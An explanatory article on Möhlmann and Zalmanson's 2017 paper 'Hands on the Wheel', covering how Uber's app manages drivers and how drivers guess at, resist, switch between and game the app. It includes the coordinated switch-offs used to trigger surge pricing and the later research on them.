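# Möhlmann and Zalmanson's "Hands on the Wheel": Uber Drivers' Autonomy under Algorithmic Management

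## The paper, its authors and management by app

*Hands on the Wheel* (2017), by Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson, is a conference paper about how drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber cope with being managed by software. Uber's app does work once done by human managers. It assigns rides, tracks how drivers carry them out and can block drivers who fall short. Möhlmann and Zalmanson call this algorithmic management. They argue that it is paradoxical, because drivers feel autonomous while Uber's business depends on controlling them. They use interviews with drivers and posts on a drivers' forum to identify four ways drivers try to regain autonomy: guessing, resisting, switching and gaming.

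### From workshop to conference

Both authors came to the subject from research on online platforms. Möhlmann, then at Warwick Business School in England, had written on digital trust in peer-to-peer services. Zalmanson was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University; Tel Aviv University, where he later worked, lists his interests as user engagement, trust between users and websites, and business models for online content. Both have kept studying algorithmic management. Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee's *Algorithmic Management* (2023) is a general account for managers, co-written with Lee, whose group had coined the term. Zalmanson has since studied companies that employ their drivers. Welcman and Zalmanson's *The Shock Absorbers of Algorithmic Management* (2025) reports that human managers there shield drivers from some of the software's pressure.

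The Uber study became public months before the paper did. A first version, with Ola Henfridsson of Warwick Business School as third author, went to Lund University's 4th International Workshop on the Sharing Economy in Sweden on 15 and 16 June 2017. On 2 August the University of Warwick issued a press release about the three researchers' work. The two-author paper followed at the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS) in Seoul from 10 to 13 December.

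Most press coverage therefore concerns the earlier version, which differs in emphasis. Warwick's release opened with "switch-offs", in which drivers log off together so that a shortage of cars will push up fares. The abstract of the December paper does not mention them. It puts the concept of algorithmic management first and lists gaming last among the four tactics. One later article, Cotton's *Gig economy study* (2019), quoted the December text at length but presented it as a new study almost two years after the conference. Also in 2019, Möhlmann and Henfridsson wrote up the research for *Harvard Business Review*, according to Warwick Business School's *Algorithmic management learning from Uber's woes*. Henfridsson is thus credited in some places and not others. When Zalmanson spoke about the study at a German conference in 2018, the programme entry, re:publica's *When Algorithms are your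 Boss*, credited all three researchers.

### Algorithmic management before 2017

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*, two years before Möhlmann and Zalmanson used it. They defined it as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the institutional arrangements that support those algorithms in practice. They studied Uber and its American rival Lyft, and described how the apps do three jobs of a human manager. The apps make decisions by pairing drivers with passengers, supply information through a map of high-fare areas, and evaluate drivers by passenger ratings and acceptance rates. These tools let a few people in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers they rarely met.

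Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities and 12 passengers, and read 128 forum posts and 132 official company posts. Drivers cooperated more readily with assignments that made sense to them. One accepted a pick-up 17 miles away because he could tell no other driver was nearer. Another turned down a distant request because he could see three cars closer to the passenger and assumed the system had made a mistake. Drivers also benefited from knowing the rules. A driver who knew that Lyft widened its search radius the longer a driver waited would switch the app off and on at traffic lights, which kept distant requests away. Drivers who didn't know this either took the long trips or refused them, which lowered their acceptance rate.

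Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most drivers wanted little say over how the software assigned rides. They suggested that freedom over working hours made up for having little control, but acknowledged that drivers might have had nothing to compare the app's system with. One man who also drove a Yellow Cab preferred the taxi system, where he could see all the waiting requests and choose among them. The sample may also have skewed the result, because 19 of the 21 drivers worked part time and none had been driving for more than a year.

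Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, took a more critical view. Between December 2014 and September 2015 they collected about 1,350 items from five drivers' forums, and they interviewed seven drivers. Uber described itself as a technology company that passed on leads to independent businesses, but Rosenblat and Stark concluded that its app produced the effects of a managed workforce. It did so largely through information asymmetry, because Uber knew far more than drivers about rides, prices and rules, and drivers had to make decisions without that knowledge. They warned that people who post on forums may hold stronger opinions than other drivers or may have come with a problem. Their argument depends more on how Uber had built the app than on how many drivers complained, because the app hid destinations from every driver.

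By 2017, the hidden destinations, the ratings and the drivers' workarounds had all been documented. Möhlmann and Zalmanson added a more precise definition of algorithmic management and interpreted drivers' responses as attempts to regain autonomy.

### The 2017 definition

Möhlmann and Zalmanson define algorithmic management as "oversight, governance and control practices" that software, not a human manager, carries out remotely over a large number of workers. *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?* (2023), a review of 172 articles on the subject by Noponen, Feshchenko and colleagues, reports this definition and contrasts it with an earlier, broader one by Lee and colleagues. Möhlmann and Zalmanson's definition requires a large, scattered workforce, so it fits a ride-hailing platform better than an office that uses scheduling software. It also covers only control, whereas Lee and colleagues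 included the help that software gives to drivers. In 2021, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues broadened the concept in *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, which treated matching workers with customers as a second dimension alongside control.

The definition includes five features. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, still gives them as the typical definition for such work.

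The first is constant tracking of workers' behaviour. Uber recorded each driver's position and speed through the phone, along with the share of requests the driver accepted. A human supervisor watches workers only some of the time. In the passages that Cotton quotes, Möhlmann and Zalmanson argue that this constant data makes the rest possible, because software can tailor decisions to each worker only if it has a record of what that worker does.

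Constant evaluation comes next. Uber passengers scored drivers after each trip, and the software only averaged their scores. Rosenblat and Stark describe passengers as taking over the role of middle managers. Uber could therefore have nearly every ride evaluated without paying supervisors to do it.

The third feature is that the system carries out decisions automatically, though "automatically" is best read as a matter of degree. In its release, Warwick describes automatic bans for low grades or for disobeying orders, but adds that the system reported anomalies for further review, which suggests that people were still involved. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, a review for the European Commission, doubts that software often takes over management completely. The food-delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodora, for instance, kept human dispatchers who tracked orders in real time and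 sorted out problems.

Fourth, workers deal with a "system" instead of with people. Möhlmann and Zalmanson mean that workers lose colleagues as well as bosses, so they have nobody to talk to and little chance to question a decision or suggest a better one. Uber's support staff, whom some drivers called "Uber's robots", did answer drivers' emails, but Rosenblat and Stark found that they usually replied from templates and had no power to negotiate.

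The last of the five features, low transparency, is the least obvious, because software follows explicit rules that a company could in principle publish. Möhlmann and Zalmanson concede this but say companies rarely do so, because they have little motive to disclose their criteria, the algorithms are complex and keep changing, and sometimes the company itself cannot fully explain a result. Lee and colleagues had earlier suggested that a company may also want to keep its users somewhat ignorant so that they cannot game the system. If so, low transparency is partly a choice, and a platform could reduce it without giving up algorithmic management.

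### A driver's shift

The features below are in the order a driver met them. Most of the figures come from 2014 and 2015. Uber varied them by city and changed them often, but accounts from 2017 describe the same features.

Drivers chose when to start a shift by opening the app. They might first have to accept new terms; a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, told Rosenblat and Stark that he could not drive until he had done so, and that Uber's cut on one class of ride had meanwhile risen from 20% to 28%. The app then showed a map with coloured areas of surge pricing, where Uber's software raised fares because requests exceeded available drivers. Drivers could use the colours to decide where to go, though they were not ordered there. The colours were an unreliable guide because the multiplier depended on the passenger's location, so a driver waiting in a zone at 3.5 times the normal fare could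 receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. More than half of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed ignored the surge map.

When an offer arrived, the driver had about 15 seconds to accept it and could refuse only by letting the time run out. The screen showed the passenger's location and rating but not the fare or destination. Möhlmann and Zalmanson write that Uber withheld the destination until the passenger was in the car, to stop drivers from cancelling rides that did not suit them. There is a good case for the rule, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge, because it can prevent drivers from refusing to serve certain neighbourhoods. But it also meant that drivers accepted rides without knowing how little they might earn. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver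 with at most $3.20, before petrol, for a trip that might have begun with a 15-minute drive to the pick-up.

Refusing a ride also counted against a driver, because it lowered their acceptance rate, the share of offered rides they accepted. Uber typically wanted a rate of 80% or 90%. British drivers faced an immediate penalty as well. Wood cites an ethnographic account in which the app logged a driver out for ten minutes after a refusal. Uber counted cancellations after acceptance separately, and in San Francisco in July 2015 it allowed only 5%.

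During the ride the phone recorded the route. A passenger who thought it was too long could complain, and Uber could cut the driver's pay afterwards. One Texan driver lost about half a fare this way and got it back only by sending in dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn.

At the end of each trip, the passenger gave the driver one to five stars. Uber averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips and generally required about 4.6. A driver who got five stars from nine passengers in ten and one star from the tenth would average exactly 4.6, while one who got four stars from everybody would fall far short. Some drivers put up signs in their cars to explain that four stars was a failing grade.

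Uber offered selected drivers a guaranteed hourly income. To qualify, they typically had to opt in, accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and maintain a specified rating. According to Warwick's release, bonus targets and commission rates in 2017 differed from driver to driver, and Uber did not explain how it calculated them. A driver who decided to go home might see a message that demand was high, with the words "Make more money, don't stop now!"

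Uber backed all this with the threat of deactivation, the removal of a driver's access to the app. Drivers could lose access for low ratings, a low acceptance rate or cancelling unprofitable rides. In 2014 an Uber representative warned one driver that further complaints about holding out for surge fares would put the account at risk.

### The autonomy paradox

Uber advertised the job with the words "Work where you want, when you want, and set your own schedule". The promise was largely true of hours, and drivers valued that flexibility. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of respondents agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. But once drivers logged on, they had seconds to accept a ride whose value they could not see, at a price they had not set. Möhlmann and Zalmanson's paradox is the conflict between drivers' sense of independence and the platform's need to control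 them.

Möhlmann and Zalmanson study felt autonomy, a worker's own sense of deciding how, when and whether to work. This differs from a driver's legal status, a question then before American courts, although drivers themselves conflated the two. Ron, who drove in New Jersey and New York, told Rosenblat and Stark that Uber said drivers could choose whether to take a trip, "so how can they penalize us for that?"

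The paradox could be seen as a bargain in which drivers give up control within the shift in return for control over when it starts and ends. Lee and colleagues' part-timers seem to have seen it that way. The bargain is less favourable to drivers who live on the income. Rosenblat and Stark argue that where ordinary fares are low, drivers must work the surge hours or meet the terms of a guarantee to earn enough, which leaves them free to choose only among the hours that pay. Uber also could not easily give drivers more control within the shift. Passengers get a car in minutes because nearby drivers accept trips quickly, including some they would have declined had they known the destination.

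## What interviews and forum posts showed about drivers' autonomy

To learn how much autonomy drivers felt they had, Möhlmann and Zalmanson used interviews with Uber drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net, an independent online forum for drivers. The University of Warwick's press release of August 2017 and *Not fare*, a news report on the research, both give this number of posts. Cotton wrote of "thousands" of posts, which is probably a mistake.

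An interviewer can ask what a driver meant and how a particular rule affected them. On a forum, drivers write to one another without a researcher's prompting, and they may admit under a username to things that could get their accounts deactivated.

### What drivers disliked

Surveillance was one of drivers' main complaints, and according to Cotton, they found it excessive and unrelenting. A driver who refused a ride or took an unusual route knew the app had recorded it, whether or not a penalty followed. Möhlmann and Zalmanson argue that such tracking can create "a constant feeling of surveillance and control" and so diminish autonomy. This link to autonomy is their interpretation of the drivers' complaints, and they did not measure it.

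Drivers also struggled to work out their pay. In a joint statement quoted in Solman's *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (2017), the researchers say drivers were "left in the dark" about their commission rates and bonus targets. Pay was even harder to follow on UberPOOL, Uber's shared-ride service for passengers heading the same way. Drivers had to accept UberPOOL or face a ban, even when the extra passengers were not worth the detour. They did not know how Uber allocated rides or how close the nearest other driver was.

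This matters for autonomy because self-employed people normally decide whether to take a job by comparing the pay with the time and cost. Drivers who could not make that comparison could still choose, but they had little information to base the choice on. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, told Rosenblat and Stark for their earlier study, "You're driving around blind."

Some drivers suspected that Uber was working against them by sending fewer rides as they neared a bonus target. Suppose a driver needs 50 trips by Sunday night and has done 47 when the requests stop. Uber would save money if the driver fell short, so the suspicion is understandable. But Sunday night may just be quiet, and a driver three trips short is more likely to notice the wait. Uber also had a reason to keep sending rides, since it offered bonuses to keep cars available for passengers. Möhlmann, writing later for Warwick Business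 School, points out that Uber had admitted using behavioural science to nudge drivers into working longer. That helps explain the distrust, though encouraging people to drive more is different from withholding rides. Even if the belief was false, it could weaken drivers' sense of autonomy, because those who held it no longer thought their own effort decided whether they earned the bonus.

When something went wrong, drivers had no manager to turn to. In the passages that Cotton quotes, they told the researchers that they had hoped for help from Uber but got slow, automated email replies. The drivers in Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* often got stock answers quickly, but some thought it took several emails to reach a person. They also said that Uber would not remove even an unfair bad rating. Drivers therefore probably cared less about speed than about having somebody consider their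 case. Zalmanson said in the University of Warwick's release that drivers had "the feeling of working for a system rather than a company", and some drivers described the experience as dehumanising.

The evidence on isolation is less clear. In the passages that Cotton quotes, Möhlmann and Zalmanson say only that workers without colleagues "may feel isolated" and tend not to form social ties, good or bad. Möhlmann's later article for Warwick Business School more firmly describes drivers as lonely, typically unacquainted with other Uber drivers in their area, and without colleagues to compare notes with, but it draws on a wider project that also involved Henfridsson and Robert Gregory.

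Isolation can make the lack of information worse, since colleagues can help a driver find out whether a pay cut or a warning is normal. The forum UberPeople.net partly filled this gap. Solman quotes the researchers as concluding that drivers used such forums to share stories and "gain social support". The posts are therefore limited evidence of isolation, because everyone who wrote them was in touch with other drivers, and the most isolated drivers would not appear in them.

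### What drivers valued

According to Möhlmann's article for Warwick Business School, choosing their own hours let drivers look after their families, study, do another job or start a business. Many jobs with a kinder manager do not offer this freedom.

None of Rosenblat and Stark's seven interviewees thought their work with Uber made them entrepreneurs, although Uber used that word in its messages to drivers. Mike, who had driven in Savannah for two or three months, called the work "just like a side gig".

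Uber's advertising blurred the difference between choosing hours and controlling the work. The advertisement that promised drivers their own schedule began "With Uber, you have total control". Some of the drivers' disappointment may have come from that promise of total control, since a driver who expected only flexible hours would have had less reason to feel misled.

### Transparency, human support and Juno

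Möhlmann and Zalmanson propose greater transparency and human support as remedies. In the passages that Cotton quotes, they suggest that both may help with the feelings of dehumanisation that drivers reported.

The objection that transparency helps drivers game the system is stronger for some kinds of information than others. Uber could explain how it calculated a driver's commission, or why one driver had a higher bonus target than another, without revealing how it matched cars to passengers. The objection is stronger for destinations, because Uber hid them to influence which rides drivers took.

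Drivers would also have to believe what Uber told them. Rosenblat and Stark describe how Uber defended fare cuts with graphs that showed demand rising and hourly earnings going up by 25%. Drivers on the forums called this "Uber math" and "propaganda", and said they had to work longer to earn the same amount. Uber's support staff said the company rotated its offers of guaranteed hourly rates to selected drivers to be as fair as possible, but Uber did not disclose how it chose who got them. Drivers would probably trust figures they could check against their own trips more than general assurances.

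Möhlmann and Zalmanson use Juno, a rival app in New York, as their example of human support. They say that Juno had people who answered drivers' questions immediately, and that several drivers named this as one of the benefits of switching and a reason for doing so. The example shows that a ride-hailing app could offer such support and that some drivers appreciated it. It doesn't show how much the support mattered, because drivers who liked it may still have switched for the money. According to Digital.NYC, Juno launched in early 2016 with a promise to take only 10% of each fare and to let drivers earn company stock. Uber's commission on its standard service, uberX, was generally between 20% and 30%.

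Gett, another ride-hailing company, bought Juno in 2017 and closed it in November 2019. City & State (2019) reported that Juno had 3.1% of the New York market that August, against 69.2% for Uber and 23.3% for Lyft. The closure is weak evidence against human support, since a small app also has to attract passengers, who gain nothing directly from a helpline for drivers. But it leaves open whether a platform can pay for such support and still compete. Uber later opened "Greenlight hubs", where drivers could get help in person. Möhlmann welcomed the hubs in her Warwick Business School article, and also recommended that companies set up formal communities for workers and involve them in designing the software.

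### How far the evidence goes

Interviews and forum posts suit the study well because its main subject is how much autonomy drivers feel they have, which drivers know best. Their accounts can also reveal practices that a company does not publicise and a researcher would not have known to ask about. If several drivers independently describe the same automated reply or the same way of avoiding a ride, the practice very likely exists. A single post is weaker evidence because people on forums exaggerate and joke. Uber called many of the comments behind the research "untrue", according to International Business Times' *Uber conspiracy*.

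The evidence cannot show how common any of this was. The 1,012 forum posts may have come from far fewer drivers, since one person can post many times and many forum posts are replies. Uber had about 400,000 drivers in the United States alone by 2015. Henfridsson said in the University of Warwick's release that "most" drivers also used rival apps, but that claim can safely apply only to the drivers the researchers studied.

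Drivers who post on forums are also unlikely to be typical. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a later study, collected a much larger set of posts from UberPeople.net. It sampled eight of the forum's themed sections and found that most posts came from three, Advice, Complaints and Stories. Drivers who have had an ordinary week have little to add to these sections. Posting also peaked between 2019 and mid-2020, probably because of legal disputes over drivers' employment status, so the mood of a forum may depend partly on the news. Location is another problem. On the largest forum that Rosenblat and Stark used, people could register with minimal contact details, and most described themselves as drivers in the United States. If Möhlmann and Zalmanson's posts came from a similar mix of people, many would reflect the rules of cities other than New York and London.

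The study could understate drivers' unhappiness as well as overstate it. According to Uber data cited by Rosenblat and Stark, only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active a little over a year later. Some of those who left had presumably disliked the work most, and a study of current drivers would miss them. We cannot tell from the interviews or posts which bias is larger.

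Drivers' accounts also cannot show whether their beliefs about the software were true. A driver may truthfully report that requests stopped three trips short of a bonus, but cannot know whether they would have stopped without it. To test the belief, researchers would need trip records so they could compare the waiting times of drivers close to a target with those of drivers in the same area at the same hour who had no bonus at stake. Researchers have used similar data to examine other parts of Uber's system. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), itself a long-term study of Uber's pay and pricing, lists a 2015 study of surge pricing in major American cities and the FairFare project, which gathers data from workers to estimate the share of fares that Uber keeps.

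Combining interviews with posts solves some of these problems. A complaint that appears in both is unlikely to be just a product of an interviewer's questions or of the bravado that forums encourage. Interviews can also reach drivers who never post. But both sources consist of drivers' accounts, so neither includes what drivers could not see. The two sources may not be independent either. The researchers found that drivers' stories on the forum "were echoed by other drivers", in the conclusion that Solman quotes. An interviewee who says that rides become scarce near a bonus may have noticed it at work or read it on UberPeople.net. The overlap is greater when researchers find their interviewees through the forum, as *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* did for some of its interviews.

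It is even harder to establish whether control by software caused the resentment, because drivers had other grievances. In January 2016 Uber cut fares in 100 North American cities. Rosenblat and Stark put the uberX cut at 20% in New York, one of the two cities in the 2017 study. Drivers there could have been angry mainly about money. Uber's power to set fares is a form of control, but a human manager who cut pay by a fifth would also have caused resentment.

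Studies of other platforms also suggest that algorithmic management does not always feel oppressive. *Dependence and non-intervention* (Oppegaard, 2026) draws on extensive fieldwork with taxi-platform drivers in Oslo. These drivers could not negotiate with the software, which was opaque and unpredictable, yet they stressed their flexibility and did not necessarily experience the system as control. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* summarises an ethnographic study of couriers for the food-delivery app Wolt, who saw the company's practices as less "harsh" and "despotic" than Uber's. Neither finding contradicts what drivers in New York and London said about Uber, but if workers under similar software feel differently about it, then pay, local conditions or how a company uses its software must account for some of the resentment that Möhlmann and Zalmanson found.

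## Guessing, resisting, switching and gaming

Möhlmann and Zalmanson describe four tactics that drivers used against the app. Each gives drivers back something that self-employed people usually have. Guessing helps them understand the terms of their work, resisting lets them turn down jobs, switching gives them a choice of platforms, and gaming gives them some influence over prices.

### Guessing and the urge to act

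Guessing means trying to work out what the system is doing and why. Some drivers, for example, suspected that Uber sent them fewer rides when they were near a bonus target. In a forum post that the University of Warwick quoted in its press release, a driver stopped receiving UberPOOL requests after ignoring them for two or three days, and wrote, "I guess uber thinks they are punishing me". The driver knew only that the requests had stopped. Uber may have meant it as a punishment, or its software may just have sent shared rides to drivers who were more likely to accept them.

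A guess gives drivers something to base a decision on, and it can make them feel less helpless even if it is wrong. But acting on a wrong guess can cost them money. A driver who wrongly believes that Uber is withholding rides may go home just before a busy hour, three trips short of a bonus.

The researchers treat guessing as the start of the other tactics. In the conclusion that Solman quotes, drivers guess at the system's intentions and share their stories on UberPeople.net, where other drivers echo them, "creating an urge to act". Drivers then resist, switch and game. This is plausible, because a driver who learns that others have had the same trouble is less likely to blame bad luck. But guessing could also come after acting, as it did for the driver who ignored UberPOOL requests and then came up with the theory about punishment.

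Drivers may have to guess less under a European Union directive that requires platforms to tell workers the main factors behind automated decisions. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2026. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated the effect of disclosure on 500 drivers in Manhattan, each played by a large language model trying to maximise the driver's income. The simulated platform offered drivers money to move to other areas. They declined about 80% of these offers when they did not know the rules and about 25% when they did. Real drivers may react differently, but the result suggests that some refusals come from a lack of information rather than opposition to the platform. Disclosure could also help drivers who want to game the system, since a switch-off depends on knowing how surge pricing works.

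### Resisting UberPOOL

Resisting means refusing work that Uber assigns. Some drivers ignored UberPOOL requests. Others accepted the first passenger and then logged off so that the app could not add a second passenger and a detour. Both gave drivers more say over which rides they took. Logging off was probably safer, because the driver completed a ride and left no request unanswered.

The driver who ignored the requests seems to have got away with it, despite the threat of a ban. The driver had gone months without a request and found the supposed punishment funny. One post cannot show how often Uber carried out the threat, but it suggests that drivers sometimes had more room to refuse than the rules implied.

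What drivers gained financially by logging off after the first passenger is less clear. Henfridsson said in the release that they "still pocket the 30 per cent commission for UberPOOL", instead of the usual 10 per cent. But commission normally means Uber's share of the fare, which drivers do not pocket. The figures cannot be the drivers' share either, because drivers on Uber's standard service usually kept at least 70%. Solman took the researchers to mean that drivers earned a much lower commission on UberPOOL, the opposite of what the quotation implies. Warwick Business School published the same figures without explaining them. The figures are safest set aside, since the tactic makes sense without them as long as the driver was paid for the first passenger and avoided the detour.

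Other researchers have also documented drivers' dislike of UberPool. Reid-Musson, MacEachen and Bartel (2020), in *'Don't take a poo!'*, examined how drivers mockingly rebranded it. The driver in the Warwick study may have been making the same joke, since Warwick Business School's version of the post has "uberpoop" where the university's has "uberpool".

### Switching between apps

Switching means driving for Uber's rivals, either alongside Uber or instead of it. Henfridsson said that drivers also used Lyft, Juno and Gett, and took a ride from whichever app offered one first. They could therefore choose between platforms as freelancers choose between clients. Switching also made resisting easier, because a driver with a second app open could let a poor offer from Uber lapse without sitting idle. Deactivation became less of a threat, because a driver who lost access to Uber could still earn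 something elsewhere.

A driver carrying Lyft passengers could hardly meet Uber's conditions for a guaranteed hourly income. Switching to Lyft also did not free drivers from algorithmic management, because Lyft used it too.

### Gaming and the switch-off

Gaming means using the system's own rules to get a result Uber did not intend. The best-known example is the switch-off, which drivers use to trigger surge pricing.

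The main evidence in the press release is an exchange on the London section of the forum. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." The fuller version in *Not fare* shows that someone asked why. The driver replied, "Less supply high demand = surge." Another driver warned that Uber would find out. The first driver answered that Uber already knew, "cos it happens every week", and added, "Deactivation en masse coming soon." The University of Warwick took this last remark as a sign that drivers were organising a mass log-off. But drivers normally used "deactivation" for losing access to the app, so the driver may have been joking that Uber was about to ban them all. The exchange was also about two years old when newspapers reported it. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes the same words from a 2015 thread called "Log off until surge!!!"

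A switch-off gives drivers some influence over fares, which no driver could change alone. In return they give up some individual freedom, because the tactic works only if they log off when the group does.

Logging off can also lose drivers money. In this invented example, a driver who normally earns £0.40 a minute logs off for the first 15 minutes of an hour and loses £6. Fares then rise to 1.5 times the normal level, so the driver earns £0.60 a minute. If the surge lasts for the remaining 45 minutes, the driver makes £27, which is £3 more than the usual £24 an hour. If it lasts only 10 minutes, the driver makes £6 during the surge and £14 in the 35 minutes after it, which is £4 less than usual. The driver breaks even if the surge lasts 30 minutes, because each minute of it brings in an extra £0.20 towards the lost £6. In general, the break-even time is the number of minutes offline divided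 by the amount by which the surge multiplier exceeds one.

The example assumes that the driver always has passengers. A driver waiting in a car park loses little by logging off, and may need only one request at the higher fare to earn more overall. But higher fares put some passengers off, and the surge may end quickly once all the drivers return.

A driver who ignores the plan and works through the first 15 minutes earns more than those who follow it, making £33 with the long surge and £26 with the short one. Every driver would therefore rather keep working while the others log off, which makes a switch-off hard to sustain.

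In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) modelled this temptation as a game between two drivers. On average, the drivers have between one and two passengers to share, and each can briefly switch off the app. If only one does, the fare rises and the driver who stayed online is certain to get a passenger, while the other relies on the remaining demand. If both do, the fare rises further and they share the passengers equally. The table applies the game's formulas to invented fares, with a normal fare of £10 and a maximum surge of £5, and assumes that higher fares do not put passengers off.

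| Drivers' choices | Average of 1.2 passengers | Average of 1.8 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | £6.00 each | £9.00 each |
| One switches off | £10.83 online, £2.17 offline | £12.22 online, £9.78 offline |
| Both switch off | £9.00 each | £13.50 each |

With 1.2 passengers, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both switched off. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.8 passengers, each driver earns more by switching off whatever the other does. At some levels of demand in between, a driver earns more by switching off only if the other does the same. A forum post could make a difference there, because it gives drivers some reason to expect that others will join in. Schröder and colleagues found that switching off is profitable in fewer situations when passengers are more sensitive to price.

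### The 2017 coverage and Uber's reply

In August 2017, newspapers reported a study of drivers' autonomy as a story about collusion. The Times wrote that drivers were "secretly colluding", and the headline of the article's reprint, *Not fare*, added that this was "to exploit passengers". Slashdot's *Uber Drivers Gang Up To Cause Surge Pricing, Research Says* passed on a similar account from The Telegraph. On a computer-security blog, Schneier (2017) presented the switch-offs as a hack in *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing*.

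Warwick's own release had led with the switch-offs before journalists emphasised them. Some journalists also gave the drivers' side. The Times reported that the researchers found the behaviour understandable in people who rarely dealt with a human boss, and Solman also covered UberPOOL and the rival apps. But the word "collusion" focuses on the harm to passengers rather than the conditions drivers were reacting to. One reader of Schneier's blog suggested "micro-strike" instead, which makes it clear that the drivers had a dispute with Uber, though passengers pay more under either name.

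Uber told The Times that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards to prevent it. It also called many of the drivers' comments untrue. The forum exchange does not refute Uber's account, because it shows one driver urging others to log off and saying that they did so every week, but not how many took part or whether fares rose. Uber had the records to answer both questions, but its reply in *Not fare* includes no figures. The safeguards suggest that Uber took the possibility seriously, but they do not prove that switch-offs were rare.

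### Reagan National Airport

Stronger evidence came from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, in May 2019. The local television station WJLA reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that Uber and Lyft drivers there switched off their apps together for a minute or two several times a night, then came back online to take rides at the higher fare. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes a driver who said that drivers knew when planes would land and switched off five minutes beforehand. The driver told WJLA that fares then surged by "$10, $12, sometimes $19".

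The tactic was much easier at the airport than it would have been for drivers scattered across London. Between 120 and 150 drivers waited in one car park, sometimes for hours, so they could agree on a plan in person and probably see who was breaking it. They knew when passengers would arrive, and they lost little by going offline while they waited. In the invented example above, two minutes offline would cost £0.80, and four minutes of surge would make up for it.

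Lyft responded by warning that drivers who tampered with surge pricing could be deactivated. Uber again said the practice was not widespread, according to Complex's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Reportedly Tricking the App to Charge Riders*, but WJLA later reported it in other American cities.

These reports still depended on what drivers said. Schröder and colleagues added price data by collecting about 28 million of Uber's fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. For the route from Reagan National Airport to Washington's Union Station, they separated the surge from the part of the fare that depends on distance and travel time, then compared the surge with the number of seats on arriving planes, a rough measure of demand. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., fares surged briefly and repeatedly with no apparent relation to the number of arriving seats, even when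 the researchers allowed for a delay between landing and requesting a ride.

Together with the drivers' accounts, this makes it very likely that switch-offs raised fares at the airport. Uber's claim that its safeguards prevented this is not credible there. The evidence is weaker for the other places where Schröder and colleagues found similar surges, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and New York. They could not see how many drivers were online, and they acknowledge that the price patterns do not directly prove manipulation, though they consider it likely. The data are also from 2019, so they cannot confirm that the London drivers succeeded in 2015.

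### Whether drivers gain

Switching off the app can raise fares without leaving drivers better off. Yu and colleagues cite Möhlmann and Zalmanson's description of gaming as a way to regain autonomy, and ask whether it also raises drivers' total earnings. In their mathematical model, drivers go offline when the price falls below one level and return when it rises to another. Their return pushes the price down again, and the cycle repeats.

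Unlike the two-driver game, their model accounts for the distance to the next passenger, which gives drivers a reason to stick to the plan. A driver who stays online alone has to serve the whole area, so the next passenger may be a long drive away. Waiting offline with the others can then be the better choice, and the cycle can sustain itself.

But in areas with enough drivers and passengers, the cycle leaves drivers worse off as a group. They lose time while offline, and many then take rides after the price has fallen. In one of the model's examples, drivers stay offline for ten minutes while the price rises from $11.35 to $31.35, then work for ten minutes while it falls back. These prices exclude a payment for drivers' costs. Without the cycle, the price would have stayed at $41.59, which is higher than the cycle's peak.

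The model compares the cycle with an ideal price, the one a platform would set to get the best overall result for passengers and drivers. The drivers at Reagan National could still have gained from a switch-off if Uber's ordinary fares were lower than that price.

Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price as a remedy, because drivers have less reason to log off if fares cannot fall far. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested temporarily banning drivers who log out. That might also work, but it would restrict drivers' freedom to stop and start when they like, which they valued most about the job.

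## How later studies used and tested the paper

Later researchers have used both a definition and a set of tactics from *Hands on the Wheel*. Noponen and colleagues cite the definition in their review, and Yu and colleagues cite the account of gaming in their model of switch-offs, but neither group tests the paper. Möhlmann and Zalmanson later revised both the definition and the tactics, and other researchers have asked whether the tactics give drivers more autonomy or mainly keep them driving.

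### How the authors revised their account

Möhlmann and Henfridsson's 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article covered what people hate about being managed by algorithms. In a report of a 2022 panel discussion, Benlian, Wiener and colleagues list the three complaints in the article as constant surveillance, dehumanisation and a lack of transparency. They treat the article, along with Rosenblat and Stark's study, as typical of research on the "dark side" of algorithmic management.

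The full academic article took longer and was more balanced. The journal *MIS Quarterly* received the manuscript on 20 December 2017, a week after the Seoul conference ended, and accepted it in November 2020 after four revisions. By then, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues had added interviews with Uber executives and engineers, which partly make up for the conference paper's reliance on drivers' accounts, although Uber's staff had their own reasons to describe the software favourably.

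The 2021 article also redefines algorithmic management as the large-scale use of a platform's data to build "learning algorithms that carry out coordination and control functions traditionally performed by managers". Benlian and colleagues adopt this definition. The 2017 definition did not require the software to learn. When software does learn, drivers' tactics can become part of its data. For example, a driver who ignores every UberPOOL request gives Uber a record that they avoid shared rides.

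Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues trace drivers' behaviour to tensions over how they do the work, what they earn and whether they belong to anything. Drivers respond either like traders in a market or like members of an organisation. According to the summary in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, the market-like responses are bypassing and switching, and the organisation-like ones are striking and embracing.

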